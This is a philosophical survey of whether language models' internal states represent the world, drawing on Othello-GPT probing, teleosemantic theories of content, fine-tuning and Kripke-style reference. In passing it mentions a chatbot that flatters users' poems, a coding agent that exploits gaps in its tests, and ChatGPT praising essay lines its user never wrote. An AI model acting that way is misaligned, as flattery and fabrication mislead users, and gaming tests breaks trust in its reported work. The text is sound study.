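The researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as "F5 D6 C3", and the model received no rules, board or colours. After training, its top prediction was illegal in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games, because a model trained without one of the four possible opening moves made illegal predictions only 0.02% of the time on games it had never seen.

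Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. As a control, they did the same with an untrained network.

| Probe | Lowest error, untrained network | Lowest error, trained network |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 20.4% |
| Nonlinear | 25.4% | 1.7% |

The nonlinear probe could almost always determine the board state from the trained network's activations, but the probe may have computed the board itself. In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) imagine a probe that learns the rules of Othello during its own training, extracts the list of moves from the activations, and uses the rules to compute the board. The control gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because the same kind of probe did badly on an untrained network, which also preserves information about the moves. Still, the untrained network may preserve the moves in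 a form that is harder to use.

Even if the activations represent the board, the model may not use that representation. To test this, Li and colleagues edited the represented board and observed how the predictions changed. If a white disc stood on E6, for example, they adjusted the activations until the probe classified E6 as black, and repeated this at each later layer. They then took as many of the model's top predictions as there were legal moves on the edited board, and compared the two sets. Each illegal move among the predictions therefore meant that a legal move was missing, so it counted as two errors.

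In 1,000 ordinary positions, the edit reduced the average number of errors from 2.68 to 0.12. In another 1,000, where the edit produced boards that no legal game could reach, the average fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The second result matters more, because the model can't have learned from its training games what to predict on those boards.

This is strong evidence that the model can use the board state. A random disturbance would be very unlikely to produce exactly the moves that become legal when one disc changes colour. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) recommends checking this directly by comparing an edit with matched changes in random directions.

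A failed edit is harder to interpret than a successful one. In one example, Li and colleagues changed a disc's colour at the fifth layer, and the next layer changed it back. The new colour lasted only because they repeated the edit. If they had edited one layer and seen no effect, they might have wrongly concluded that the model didn't use the square.

### Black and white, or mine and yours

Because linear probes performed poorly, Li and colleagues concluded that the model encoded the board nonlinearly. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the model encodes whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent. The earlier probes had performed poorly because they were trained to detect whether the disc was black or white.

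Suppose one number is +1 when a disc is "mine" and −1 when it is "yours", and another is +1 when black is about to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black when the two numbers have the same sign and white when they differ. No weighted sum of the two gives the right colour in all four cases, so a linear probe for colour must fail in at least one. A linear probe for "mine" needs only the first number.

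With the new labels, linear probes were 99.6% accurate, compared with 75% for black and white. Nanda and colleagues could also edit the board much more simply, by adding a "mine", "yours" or "empty" vector to the activations. The average number of errors fell from 2.72 to 0.10 when they changed a disc's owner, and from 2.73 to 0.02 when they erased a disc. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) treats the linear result as an answer to the worry that the probe itself works out the board, since a weighted sum is too simple to do that from a list of moves.

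*Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) confirmed the advantage of the new labels and found that linear probes succeeded even on a single-layer model. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), the directions the probes find for the 64 squares also form a pattern resembling the layout of the board. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because Li and colleagues found a jumbled version of the grid even in an untrained network. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) reports that the separate probes share a subtler structure, which distinguishes squares from colours.

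A high accuracy can also include easy successes. Discs never leave their squares, so someone who remembered who had placed each disc, and ignored every change of colour, would already be right about most of the board. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) takes this no-flip board as a floor and calculates how much of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy a probe closes. A linear probe for "mine" and "yours" was 99% accurate and closed 92% of the gap. A nonlinear probe for black and white was 89% accurate but closed only 45%, since the floor was already at about 80%:

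(0.89 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = 0.45

That probe was less accurate than the original nonlinear probes, which reached about 98%, so the low figure is partly due to the probe itself. The comparison still supports Nanda and colleagues' choice of labels.

Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello and found that they learned very similar features of the board. They report up to 99% accuracy in what they call "unsupervised grounding". The similarity makes it unlikely that the original result was a quirk of one network, but it doesn't settle what the features are about, as Landau and Keren argued for AI models in general. For chess, *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) proposes a stricter test with adversarial sequences of moves, since a model that does well in typical games may still lose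 track of the board in unusual ones.

### Can use and does use

Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the thirtieth move, Othello-GPT sometimes worked out the right legal moves at an earlier layer than the complete board. This became more common towards the end of the game. They suggest that a simpler method may be enough when few squares are empty. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) gives the more usual description, in which the model first updates its record of the board and then uses the record to predict legal moves.

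Yet when Nanda and colleagues edited the board in 1,000 late positions, the predictions still changed to match, with an average of only 0.112 errors. So an intervention can show that changing a state affects the output, even if the model doesn't need that state to produce its usual output. They also saw similar trends with less demanding definitions of a correct board. This makes it less convincing to reply that the model needs only part of the board to find legal moves, and that this part may be ready in time.

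### Harding's three criteria

Harding proposes three general criteria for judging claims that a model's activations represent a property. The activations should carry information about the property, the model should use this information for its task, and an activation vector should be able to misrepresent the property. Harding treats these criteria as components that different theories can adapt, not as a new theory of representation.

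A successful probe meets the first criterion. For the second, a researcher makes an edit, a, that satisfies two conditions:

- H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h)), for every plausible probe g for the property Z
- D(g′(h) ‖ g′(a(h))) ≈ 0, for every plausible probe g′ for any other property

H measures a probe's uncertainty, and D measures how far its predictions move. The edit should therefore make probes for Z less certain without changing the predictions of probes for anything else. If the output then gets worse in the expected way, the model was using the information about Z.

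Suppose a model continues "the man with the children" with "is" at 99% probability and "are" at 1%. After an edit that removes information about grammatical number, it should give each about 50%. If it switched to "was" and "were" instead, its output might be worse, but that would not be evidence that the model had been using number.

To test for misrepresentation, a researcher edits the state towards the correct label and checks whether the output improves. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a possible explanation is that it represents "waltzes" as a verb. If so, editing the state so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun should make BERT more likely to classify the sentence as grammatical. The Othello edits instead make a correctly represented board incorrect, and the model then predicts moves that would be legal on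 the incorrect board.

The second condition on edits is the hardest to meet. Since probes can read each square of Othello-GPT's board with a weighted sum, another weighted sum should give a good estimate of who is ahead. Predicting legal moves doesn't require this estimate, because legality doesn't depend on who is winning. Pushing the activations along the direction that corresponds to being ahead would change the encoded colours of several squares, as probes for those squares would show. The model's predictions would probably change as a result, but that wouldn't show that the model keeps track of the score.

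Harding accepts that researchers can test for only some other properties and that correlated properties may be impossible to change separately. In such cases, Harding allows that it may be indeterminate which of them the state represents. The problem is worse if researchers train the intervention to have the desired effect, because the training may produce an edit that has this effect but has little to do with how the model normally works. *Parasite Features* (2026) investigates spurious pathways of this kind with trained interventions on grammatical agreement and arithmetic.

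Harding deliberately sets aside the grounding problem. The researcher specifies the task, so whether a state is correct depends on that choice, much as it depends on the auditor's intended meaning in Quigley and Maynard's audits. An Othello researcher who specifies the task as predicting legal moves can test whether the model uses its internal encoding of the board for that task, but the test can't establish that this task is the one that matters for the state's content.

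### Information, usability and use

Disagreements about what a model represents are sometimes disagreements about the word. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that neuroscientists, computer scientists and philosophers work with three concepts of representation:

1. A state represents whatever it carries information about.
2. A state represents something if the information is relevant to the system's goals, or is in a format that the system could use.
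3. A state represents something if the system actually uses it, so that changing the state changes what happens later in the system.

Othello-GPT illustrates the difference between the first two concepts. Given whose turn it is, "mine" and "yours" can be translated into "black" and "white", so the activations carry information about both pairs. But only "mine" and "yours" are in a format that a linear probe can read. The interventions provide evidence for the third concept.

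The third concept also allows for error, which information alone does not. In Baker and colleagues' example, someone who puts on glasses that swap left and right will at first reach to the wrong side of a cup. Her visual states carry as much information as before, but researchers can look for the state that caused her to reach as if the cup were on the other side.

They don't rank the three concepts, because each suits a different kind of research. At a 2024 conference, they asked visitors to their poster which concept they used in their own thinking and which they used in publications. No visitor reported using a more demanding concept in publications than in their own thinking. The poll was informal, but it suggests that some researchers believe more about representation than their experiments can support.

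This tolerance is sensible for researchers with different aims, but it doesn't resolve the dispute about reference, because an experiment can show that a system uses a state without showing what the state is about. Baker and colleagues acknowledge, for example, that evidence that frogs use a visual state to catch prey hasn't ended the debate over whether the state represents food.

### What neither method reveals

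Probes and interventions bear on different clauses of the teleosemantic schema.

| Clause of the schema | What probes contribute | What interventions contribute |
|---|---|---|
| A producer and a consumer cooperate by means of the state | Little, since a probe isn't part of the system | Evidence that later layers use the state now |
| The producer has the function of making the state when C obtains | Evidence that the state now correlates with C | Nothing direct |
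| C explains why past uses succeeded, and so why selection kept the state | Nothing direct | Evidence that the state can contribute to success now |

Neither method can distinguish the trained glass-sorting network from its chance match, because their weights are identical.

Goldstein and Levinstein treat selection as a separate condition and argue that the training of language models meets it. Even if they are right about training in general, we would still need to know which states training kept because of the information they carry. Others may be side effects, like the sound a heart makes.

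A history of selection may not determine the content of the Othello states either. A program generated the moves in the 20 million random games, so nobody placed any discs. The state for E6 might be about a disc's place in an abstract game, the program's own record of E6, or some complicated property of the list of moves. All of these varied together throughout training, so the model's predictions would have been equally successful whichever one the state was about.

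### How to test for selection

To test whether training kept a state because it carried certain information, researchers would have to study the training itself. For the state that records who owns E6, they could proceed as follows:

1. Save the model at many points in training and use a probe at each point to measure the information about E6.
2. At each point, remove this information, disturb everything else as little as possible, and measure how much the training loss rises.
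3. Compare games in which the state was right about E6 with games in which it was wrong. If training kept the state because it matched the board, the benefit should come from the first group.
4. Train new models on games in which knowing who owns E6 doesn't help, for example because any empty square next to a disc is a legal move. If the state still forms just as reliably, its usefulness for predicting moves doesn't explain why it is there.

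The following invented results for the first two steps compare the state for E6 with a state that records the opening move. Once the board is known, the opening move doesn't affect which moves are legal.

| Training step | Information about E6 | Rise in loss without it | Information about the opening move | Rise in loss without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 bits | 0.000 | 0.3 bits | 0.000 |
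| 10,000 | 0.7 bits | 0.004 | 1.1 bits | 0.000 |
| 100,000 | 1.3 bits | 0.010 | 1.6 bits | 0.000 |

At the end of training, a probe would find more information about the opening move than about E6. But only the information about E6 ever lowered the loss, so only the state that carried it could have been kept for its information. A useful state can persist for another reason, so the figures don't prove that this one was kept for its information, and the fourth step is needed.

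Training adjusts weights by small amounts, in whichever direction reduces the current loss, without comparing the model to a version that lacks the state. Researchers should therefore also measure the effect of making the state slightly stronger or weaker, because this is closer to what determines the weight updates.

### Studies that come close

*Copying Before Suppression* (2026) compares the effect of the same intervention early and late in training. The model's task is to complete a sentence about an event by giving an end year later than the starting year. The experimenters replaced the model's state for the starting year with the state from a matching sentence that had a different year, and measured how the score changed.

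| Model size (parameters) | Change in score at step 1,000 | Change in score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 160 million | +0.082 | −0.737 |
| 410 million | +0.097 | −0.667 |
| 1 billion | +0.319 | −0.733 |

In the finished models, replacing the correct year state with a wrong one ruined the score. At step 1,000, the models did slightly better with the wrong year, probably because they tended to copy the starting year when the task required a later one. At that stage, helping with this task can't have been the reason training kept the state. Perhaps training kept it because copying years is useful elsewhere in text, and a new use developed later. Testing only the finished models would have missed this change. But the scores measure performance on one task, not the loss on the training text, so they don't establish why training kept the state at either stage.

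Li and colleagues' work includes a rough version of the fourth step. They also trained a model on human championship games, where players were trying to win, and measured how much each square affected each model's top prediction. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the predicted move legal. In the championship model, many other squares mattered too. Training on games played to win seems to have affected how the model uses the board. However, the championship model was trained on only about 112,000 games, compared with 20 million for the other model, and 5.17% of its top predictions were illegal, so strategy may not explain the whole difference.

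Researchers can also intervene while a network is still learning. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) examines networks that first fit their training examples and only much later succeed on new ones. Mixing the internal representations of different examples during training delayed this success. The delay remained in 30 runs that kept the overall size of the weights fixed, so a change in size doesn't explain it. But the experimenters note that mixing may also have disturbed learning in ways they didn't measure. The intervention also changed a general property of the representations, not what any one state carried information about.

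Retraining Othello-GPT on games with different rules would raise a similar problem. Changing the rule about legal moves would make the owner of E6 irrelevant, but it would also change how many moves are legal and how hard they are to predict. If the state for E6 then failed to form, researchers would need further versions of the game to find out which change was the cause.

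## Whether language models have the right selection history

Retraining Othello-GPT under changed rules could show whether training kept a state because of the information it carried. It would not show whether a language model's states can refer to cities or uranium, which the model has access to only through people's writing. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training gives some of these states the function of carrying information about the world. Some of their critics agree that training selects internal states but think it selects them for the wrong thing.

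### The argument from fine-tuning

Coelho Mollo and Millière take two conditions for reference from teleosemantics and argue that language models can meet both. In steps, the argument is:

1. A state refers to something in the world if it stands in a suitable causal-informational relation to that thing, and a history of selection has given it the function of carrying this information.
2. Text carries information about the world, because its writers perceived the world and acted in it. A model trained on text therefore has states that carry such information too.
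3. Fine-tuning for accuracy keeps some of these states because they carry it.
4. So some states of fine-tuned models refer to things in the world.

Step 1 leaves out everything that Millikan, Neander and Shea disagree about, so we can't use it to decide between a charger and a lamp. In the 2025 version of the paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call worries about determinate content misguided, at least for theories that aim to be scientific explanations. But the main dispute about fine-tuning is a worry of this kind.

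They defend step 2 by comparing models with people. Most people know of enriched uranium only from others, yet their thoughts are still about uranium. A language model would be one more link in the same chain of testimony. Text also preserves some of the world's structure, since writers tend to report events in the order in which they happened. They cite a 2021 study by Liétard and colleagues, which found that probes could predict the coordinates of places from language models' states better than chance, and that larger models gave better results. Few critics deny that the states carry such information, because it takes little for a state to carry information.

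Step 3 is more demanding. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual form of fine-tuning, a model writes several answers to each prompt and people rank them by norms such as truthfulness. Developers train a second model to predict these rankings, then adjust the first model so that its answers score well. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish the model's proximate function, predicting the next token, from the ultimate functions it performs by doing so. If raters prefer true answers, producing them becomes an ultimate function. An internal state that helps produce true answers by carrying information about the world then acquires the function of carrying that information.

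Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that a model that often makes things up can still have states that are about the world, much as a beaver's splash can mean danger despite many false alarms. They also count helpfulness as a norm that involves the world. A cake recipe, for example, helps someone only if the cake rises.

However, a reward for an answer strengthens whatever contributed to it, including good grammar. To show that a particular state persisted because of the information it carried about uranium, researchers would need training experiments like those suggested for Othello-GPT.

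### Can prediction alone be enough?

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can sometimes produce reference without any raters, because representing the world can be an efficient way to predict text. Suppose each of 1,000 facts can appear in any of 200 wordings. A model that memorised every sentence would store 200,000 items, but one that stored the facts and the wordings separately would need only 1,200. Training should therefore favour states that track the facts.

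They support this with a mathematical link between prediction and compression. A token that a model gave probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a token given probability ½ takes 1 bit and one given ⅛ takes 3. A model that predicts text better can therefore compress it into a smaller file, and the smallest file for text about a structured domain will tend to exploit that structure.

This argument works best for games. Every move in Othello-GPT's training data obeyed the rules, so tracking the board was a good way to predict the moves. Ordinary text doesn't always match the facts. Some writers deny that anyone has been to the Moon, and a model will predict their next sentence better by tracking what they believe than by tracking what happened. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the argument probably holds only in limited domains.

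They also suggest that a model can acquire a temporary function while it reads a prompt. For example, a prompt might pair a few colour words with numerical colour codes and then ask for the code for "cyan". The right answer depends on what cyan looks like, and some researchers think that a model handles such prompts through a process like learning, although its parameters don't change. If so, the model's activity during the prompt may have a function that lasts only as long as that activity. But having a function requires something in the model to persist because it worked, and a good answer to a single prompt doesn't show that anything persisted for that reason.

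### Adding images or a body

If the argument works, a model trained only on text can refer, so neither images nor a body is necessary. Coelho Mollo and Millière hold that they aren't sufficient either. Their 2023 preprint discusses CLIP, a model that learned to match photographs with captions, but they saw nothing in this training that would give its states a function concerning the things pictured.

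That verdict is hard to reconcile with their case for pretraining. If tracking a board is an efficient way to predict moves, tracking dogs may be an efficient way to match pictures of dogs with captions about them. They could answer that CLIP might succeed by using only patterns of pixels and words, but the critics say much the same about models trained on text.

Their argument about bodies is stronger. In the SayCan system, a language model breaks a request such as "bring me an apple" into steps a robot can carry out. Nobody trained the language model on whether the robot succeeded. If the robot dropped every apple, the model's states would stay the same, so the robot's movements add nothing to the states' selection history.

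### Statistics first, then beliefs

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?*, a paper at the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, accepts teleosemantics for the sake of argument and uses it to challenge the claim that models represent the world. Focusing on the requirement of a selection history, it concludes that the internal states of pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics (which words appear together), and that fine-tuning then redirects these states towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of outputs.

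One argument for the first conclusion appeals to the training objective. Pretraining keeps whatever raises the probability the model assigns to the next token, whether or not the sentence is true. *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* (2025) similarly argues that when models learn to associate "Paris" with "France" and "capital", they learn patterns in what people write about the world rather than patterns in the world itself.

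Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply that sensitivity to word patterns may be a means of tracking something else, as a frog's sensitivity to light is a means of catching flies. But a frog that responds to the right light without getting a fly goes hungry, whereas training does not penalize a model for predicting the right word when that word makes the sentence false. For ordinary text, then, the first conclusion seems plausible. The efficiency argument is strongest where text almost always matches the world, as in recorded games.

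The second conclusion supports Coelho Mollo and Millière more than it may seem to. A state that represents what a rater believes is already about something outside text, since a rater's beliefs aren't facts about word counts. The remaining question is whether fine-tuned states are about uranium or about people's beliefs about uranium.

### One state and three candidates

Suppose a pretrained model has a state, L, whose value for each city correlates with how far north the city is. During fine-tuning, users ask which of two cities is farther north, and raters judge the model's answers from memory, approving or rejecting each one. Rome is slightly farther north than New York, but some raters think it is farther south because its winters are milder. L could represent a city's true latitude, the latitude raters believe it has, or which answer they will approve.

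Suppose that each rater is wrong about 10% of the pairs. If L matches the true latitudes, each rater approves 90% of the answers. If L matches one rater's beliefs instead, that rater approves everything, but the others may not. When mistakes are independent, two raters agree if both are right or both are wrong:

0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82

| Raters' mistakes | Approval if L matches true latitudes | Approval by the other raters if L matches one rater's beliefs |
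|---|---|---|
| Independent | 90% | 82% |
| The same for every rater | 90% | 100% |

When raters' mistakes are independent, fine-tuning favours true latitudes over any one rater's opinions. But if raters share a misconception, such as that Rome is south of New York, fine-tuning pulls the model's state towards it.

A critic can point out that even in the first case L matches the raters' majority opinion, which will nearly always be right if there are many raters. Reward depends on the facts only through the raters' beliefs. If Rome were farther south but everyone's beliefs stayed the same, the same answers would earn approval, whereas different answers would if the beliefs changed and Rome didn't move. The beliefs determine the reward, unlike the light that reaches the frog, which doesn't feed it.

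The best reply is that raters' beliefs can themselves depend on where the city is. If raters look up each city in an atlas, or remember one correctly, they approve the answer because of the city's location. Latitude then helps to explain why L persisted, even though it affects approval through the raters' beliefs. The antelope's gene raised the same problem, because selection favoured a whole chain of effects and didn't pick out one link. The case for latitude is good when raters check facts but poor when they share a misconception. If shared misconceptions explain much of L's success, then interpreting L as "where people think the city is" accounts for those successes, whereas interpreting it as "where the city is" makes them a matter of luck.

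The choice affects what counts as an error. Suppose L places Rome south of New York because all the raters did. L misrepresents Rome if its content is latitude, but it is correct if its content is what raters believe.

Teleosemanticists look for a condition specific to each state, and approval is common to the successes of L and thousands of other states. If a condition became a state's content just by being present in every success, all three of the vervets' alarm calls would mean "this will help us survive". Approval is a better candidate for the content of a state with a more specific job. For example, if raters reward praise for users' poems whether or not the poems are good, a state that detects a wish for praise may well have the function of tracking what will please.

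In *What do Large Language Models Represent?*, Ruyant offers another candidate, though for the model as a whole. He treats a language model as philosophers of science treat scientific models and argues that it represents a class of appropriate linguistic production, which the model's makers construct. This fits the raters' role, but the model as a whole can represent good answers while one of its states represents something more particular, such as latitude.

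### Would any tuned controller qualify?

Goldstein and Levinstein hold that training can meet the teleosemantic condition, and they reject the objection that models can't represent the world because they were trained only to predict words. One can defend this view by pointing out that animals came to represent predators because doing so helped them survive and reproduce, even though evolution never selected for true beliefs as such.

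If training is enough, the condition may be too easy to meet. In a comment on Coelho Mollo and Millière's blog post, Wojciech Kryszak objects that people also tune the internal states of any PID controller to guide successful behaviour, and asks what the difference is. A PID controller is a common device that keeps a quantity near a target. For a heater, it computes

power = P × error + I × accumulated error + D × rate of change of error

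where the error is the target temperature minus the measured one. If the target is 20 °C and the room is at 17 °C, the error is 3. An engineer adjusts P, I and D until the temperature settles quickly.

One possible reply is that tuning didn't select the error state for the information it carries. The engineer designed the subtraction and knew what its result would stand for. Tuning determined only how strongly the heater reacts to that result, so the state's content is derived, like a fuel gauge's. But this reply doesn't exclude every controller. Suppose an automatic procedure starts with ten unlabelled sensors and strengthens the connection to the one that helps keep the room warm. That sensor's signal then has a history much like that of the docking robot's lamp state.

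A teleosemanticist should probably accept that this controller represents something very simple, such as that the room is cold. If someone puts a lamp beside the sensor, the signal will be wrong and the heater will stay off in a cold room. Accepting that the controller has content does no harm if content doesn't require a mind, but it makes the claim about language models less impressive, since a heater's state could meet the same conditions.

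*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) presses this point by asking what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. One answer is that grounding lets us say what a state is wrong about. The ICML paper also separates grounding from understanding, but it argues that a system can have understanding, at least one competence relevant to the world, without states directed at the world.

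### Harnad's rejoinder

In *Vector Grounding?* (2023), Harnad replies to the abstract of the first preprint. He agrees that people can ground most words indirectly through other words, but repeats that they must connect enough words directly to their referents, which for him means being able to recognise and handle those referents.

This threatens the comparison with uranium. Someone who learns about uranium from a book already knows from experience what metal looks like and what heavy things feel like. The post also discusses people born blind, who learn a great deal about colour from others. Harnad says they ground what they hear in their own experience, not the sighted speaker's. A language model has no experience of its own to use this way. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept in their 2026 post that a model's complete dependence on other people makes it substantially different from the biological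 case.

Their best reply is that Harnad's regress concerns how a learner comes to understand words. A learner with only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary looks up one symbol and finds only more symbols. On a teleosemantic theory, a state gets its content from its causes and its history of selection, which extend beyond the system, so nothing inside the system has to look up what the state means. A frog, for example, doesn't have to interpret its own visual state for that state to have content. So the regress doesn't show that a model's states lack reference, but it may well show that text alone can't give a model the understanding that Harnad has in mind.

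He writes that the words of a language model mean something to us but nothing to the model. Coelho Mollo and Millière claim only that states have content, not that those states mean anything to the model, so the two sides are partly addressing different questions. They do disagree about whether reference requires an ability to pick things out. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks whether reference itself needs the human kind of involvement with the world, or whether that is only one way to achieve it.

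### From frogs to raters

Cojocariu doubts that teleosemantics applies to language models at all. The theory became credible through its application to frogs, bees and bacteria. In those cases, the world selects the organism, the organism's own needs set the standard, and success means coping with the world. For a language model, text selects, raters set the standard, and success means producing suitable language. Cojocariu grants that this is real selection but thinks the model's connection with the world derives only from the raters.

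A borrowed standard doesn't seem enough to rule out reference. When a trainer teaches a dog to find explosives, the dog gets its reward if the trainer believes it has found some. The dog doesn't need explosives and the standard is the trainer's, yet the dog's state is surely about a smell or a substance, not the trainer's belief. Cojocariu could reply that the dog smells the explosives itself. This suggests that the problem for a language model is its lack of contact with the things it supposedly represents.

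Cojocariu distinguishes causal ancestry from causal coupling when discussing contact. The frog's detector is coupled to the fly, which controls it from moment to moment, so the detector stops firing when the fly leaves. Past fires are in the causal ancestry of a language model's states for "fire", but no fire controls those states now. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" and "storm" soon changes, because going outside can kill them and storms bring dust instead of rain. The model keeps recommending stepping outside for fresh air until it trains on text from Mars.

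The story shows that the model doesn't keep up with the world, but the model could still refer to it. Someone who spends ten years alone on an island will have outdated beliefs about who is prime minister, but those beliefs are still about the country's government. We might say that the model's states are correct about Earth, or that they misrepresent Mars. Teleosemanticists already have to allow something like this, since on their view the docking robot's lamp state keeps its content in a room where the lamp is no longer linked to the charger.

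Still, the islander once had some contact with the world, and present coupling could be necessary for the simplest kind of reference even if it isn't for beliefs. Teleosemanticists developed their theories largely for perceptual and signalling states, so extending them to a system connected to the world only through testimony needs a separate argument, and the comparison with human testimony supplies only part of it.

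Cojocariu also argues that a rater passes the model only a number, which reflects a judgement about text. But natural selection doesn't pass a lineage of frogs any information about flies either; the frogs only survive or die. On teleosemantic theories, a state's content depends on why the state was kept, so the reward doesn't have to transmit content.

### Purpose without history

All of these arguments assume that a model's past gives its states their functions. *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics* (2026) proposes basing functions on people's present purposes instead. On this account, a system's "deployment function" is what people design, deploy or use it to do, even if its training rewarded something else. The function of a part of the system is whatever it does that helps the system do this.

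Hurshman objected in 2024 that engineers can't give functions to the parts of a network they don't understand. The paper answers with the example of Roman concrete, which lasts unusually well in seawater because some of its minerals form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans knew nothing about these structures, but they wanted concrete that would survive the sea, so on this account the minerals had the function of forming the plates.

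Under this proposal, if people use the chatbot to answer questions about geography, the latitude state L has the function of carrying information about latitude. Its value for Rome is then an error even if every rater shared the misconception. The paper argues that this suits researchers who study a model's internal states, since they usually want to know why the model fails at the tasks people use it for now.

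The drawback is that the content can change while the model stays the same. A polling company might use the same chatbot to find out where people think cities are, and L's value for Rome would then be correct. The content would also depend on users' intentions. That may be the right account for artefacts, but it gives up the independence from human interpretation that Coelho Mollo and Millière wanted to establish.

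### Training on outcomes

Some newer systems depend less on raters' opinions. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to vision-language-action models, such as Google's Gemini Robotics and Physical Intelligence's π-series. Developers train these on images, language, readings of the robot's posture, records of movements and descriptions of tasks. Coelho Mollo and Millière think some of the resulting states persist because they help the system choose actions that change the world in a certain way.

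How far this is true depends on the training. If a robot learns only to reproduce recorded movements, training corrects it when it departs from the recordings, not when it drops the cup. This is close to their thought experiment about a network that predicts recordings from brain implants, which they used to show that sensory data alone don't determine reference. The recordings may show successful actions, but success then affects the robot only by influencing which examples it is trained on, as truth affects a language model by influencing what people write.

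Selection by outcomes is clearer in a 2020 experiment by Felix Hill and colleagues, which the 2023 preprint describes. An agent explored a virtual room, looked at unfamiliar objects and received their names, such as "This is a dax". After the objects and the agent had moved to random positions, the agent had to follow instructions such as "pick up a dax". It got a reward only if it succeeded, and the reward did not depend on anyone approving a sentence about a dax. Coelho Mollo and Millière see little doubt that this agent's states refer to things in its virtual world.

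Even so, something has to measure the outcome. Suppose developers reward a programming agent when its code passes a set of tests. A state that predicts good code may then represent whether the code works or only whether it will pass. The tests play the same role as the raters' beliefs in the latitude case. A gap in the tests has the same effect as a mistake the raters share, because it lets the same bad code earn the reward every time.

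### Which part of an agent refers?

An agent may combine a language model with a memory, a planning module and tools such as a search engine. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether the content then belongs to the language model, to the planning module, to the temporary state of the whole system or to a loop of actions over time. They suggest that different parts may acquire content through different histories.

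A greenhouse agent might use a language model to read moisture sensors and write notes such as "bed 3 dry". A planning network reads the notes and opens the valves, and healthy plants earn a reward. If the reward adjusts only the planner, the planner's states can gain functions concerning the plants and the soil, while the language model's states keep whatever functions they had before. If the reward adjusts both, states in both can gain new functions. If it adjusts neither, but the developers try several agents and keep the one that grows the best plants, they select the whole agent, and a part gains a function only if it contributed to the agent's success.

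Coelho Mollo and Millière say that any theory of content in artificial networks should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain how error is possible, identify which internal states carry the content, and help predict what happens when someone changes those states. They add that the content may not match any human concept, because training may favour features that people have no reason to notice.

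The greenhouse notes show how these tasks can help. Suppose someone has wired sensor 3 backwards, so the language model writes "bed 3 dry" when the bed is wet and "bed 3 wet" when it is dry. Nobody retrains the language model, but after losing some plants, the planner learns to keep valve 3 closed when the note is "bed 3 dry" and to open it when the note is "bed 3 wet".

On Millikan's theory, the note "bed 3 dry" has come to mean, for the planner, that bed 3 is wet, because keeping the valve closed led to healthy plants when the bed was wet. This meaning also lets us predict correctly that if someone changes the note to "bed 3 wet", the planner will water the bed, whereas the English meaning would lead us to expect the valve to stay closed. Yet anyone who opens the memory file will take "bed 3 dry" to mean that the bed is dry, which is what it means in English.

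## Reference inherited from human speakers

The words in the greenhouse note "bed 3 dry" had a meaning in English before the planner learned to use them. The words a language model produces may likewise refer because people have long used them to refer, regardless of what functions training gave the model's internal states.

Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, adapt an example from Putnam. Ants crossing the sand happen to form the pattern "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete", and a friend called Luke, who is taking a logic class, texts the same words. The ants have said nothing, though someone could read a message into their trail. Luke has said something false about Giuseppe Peano (Kurt Gödel proved the result), so his word "Peano" refers to Peano. Mandelkern and Linzen ask whether a model's words are more like the ants' trail or Luke's message. They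 leave aside whether the model itself refers to Peano, as a speaker does.

### Kripke's chain of use

Suppose Luke had never heard of Peano until he read a one-sentence article that made the same mistake. A view long popular in philosophy holds that a name refers to whoever fits the descriptions that speakers associate with it. The only substantive thing Luke believes about Peano is true of Gödel, so on that view his "Peano" would refer to Gödel and his message would be true, which seems wrong. Luke may also believe that Peano's contemporaries called him Peano, but even this could be a mistake. Following Saul Kripke, Mandelkern and Linzen imagine a case in which contemporaries called both men "Georg Kreisel" and each got his present name later, and even in that case Luke would be talking about Peano.

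Kripke explains this in *Naming and Necessity* (1980) by a chain of use. Someone gives a person or thing a name, and others learn the name from those who already use it. Luke got "Peano" from the article, its author got it from someone else, and the chain leads back to Peano, not Gödel. Kripke adds that whoever learns a name must intend to use it with the same reference as the person she learned it from. If she hears "Napoleon" and gives the name to her pet aardvark, she starts a new chain.

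Putnam made a similar point about general words. Many English speakers can't tell an elm from a beech. If one of them points at an elm and says "This is a beech", she has said something false, so her "beech" must refer to beeches. It does partly because she relies on experts to determine which trees are beeches.

On this account, good performance is neither necessary nor sufficient for reference. Suppose Luke takes a quiz on Peano's life and gets all 20 questions wrong. His answers are still about Peano, which is why they are wrong. If the ants traced 20 correct answers, they would still not have referred to anyone.

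Anyone who marks the quiz has to assume that the answers refer, and critics of chatbots make the same assumption about chatbot output. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (Stone and Stojnić 2026) discusses Amanda Guinzburg, a writer who asked ChatGPT to help her choose among her essays. ChatGPT praised lines that she had never written. Calling this a fabrication assumes that ChatGPT's words were about her essays.

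### Can a language model be a link?

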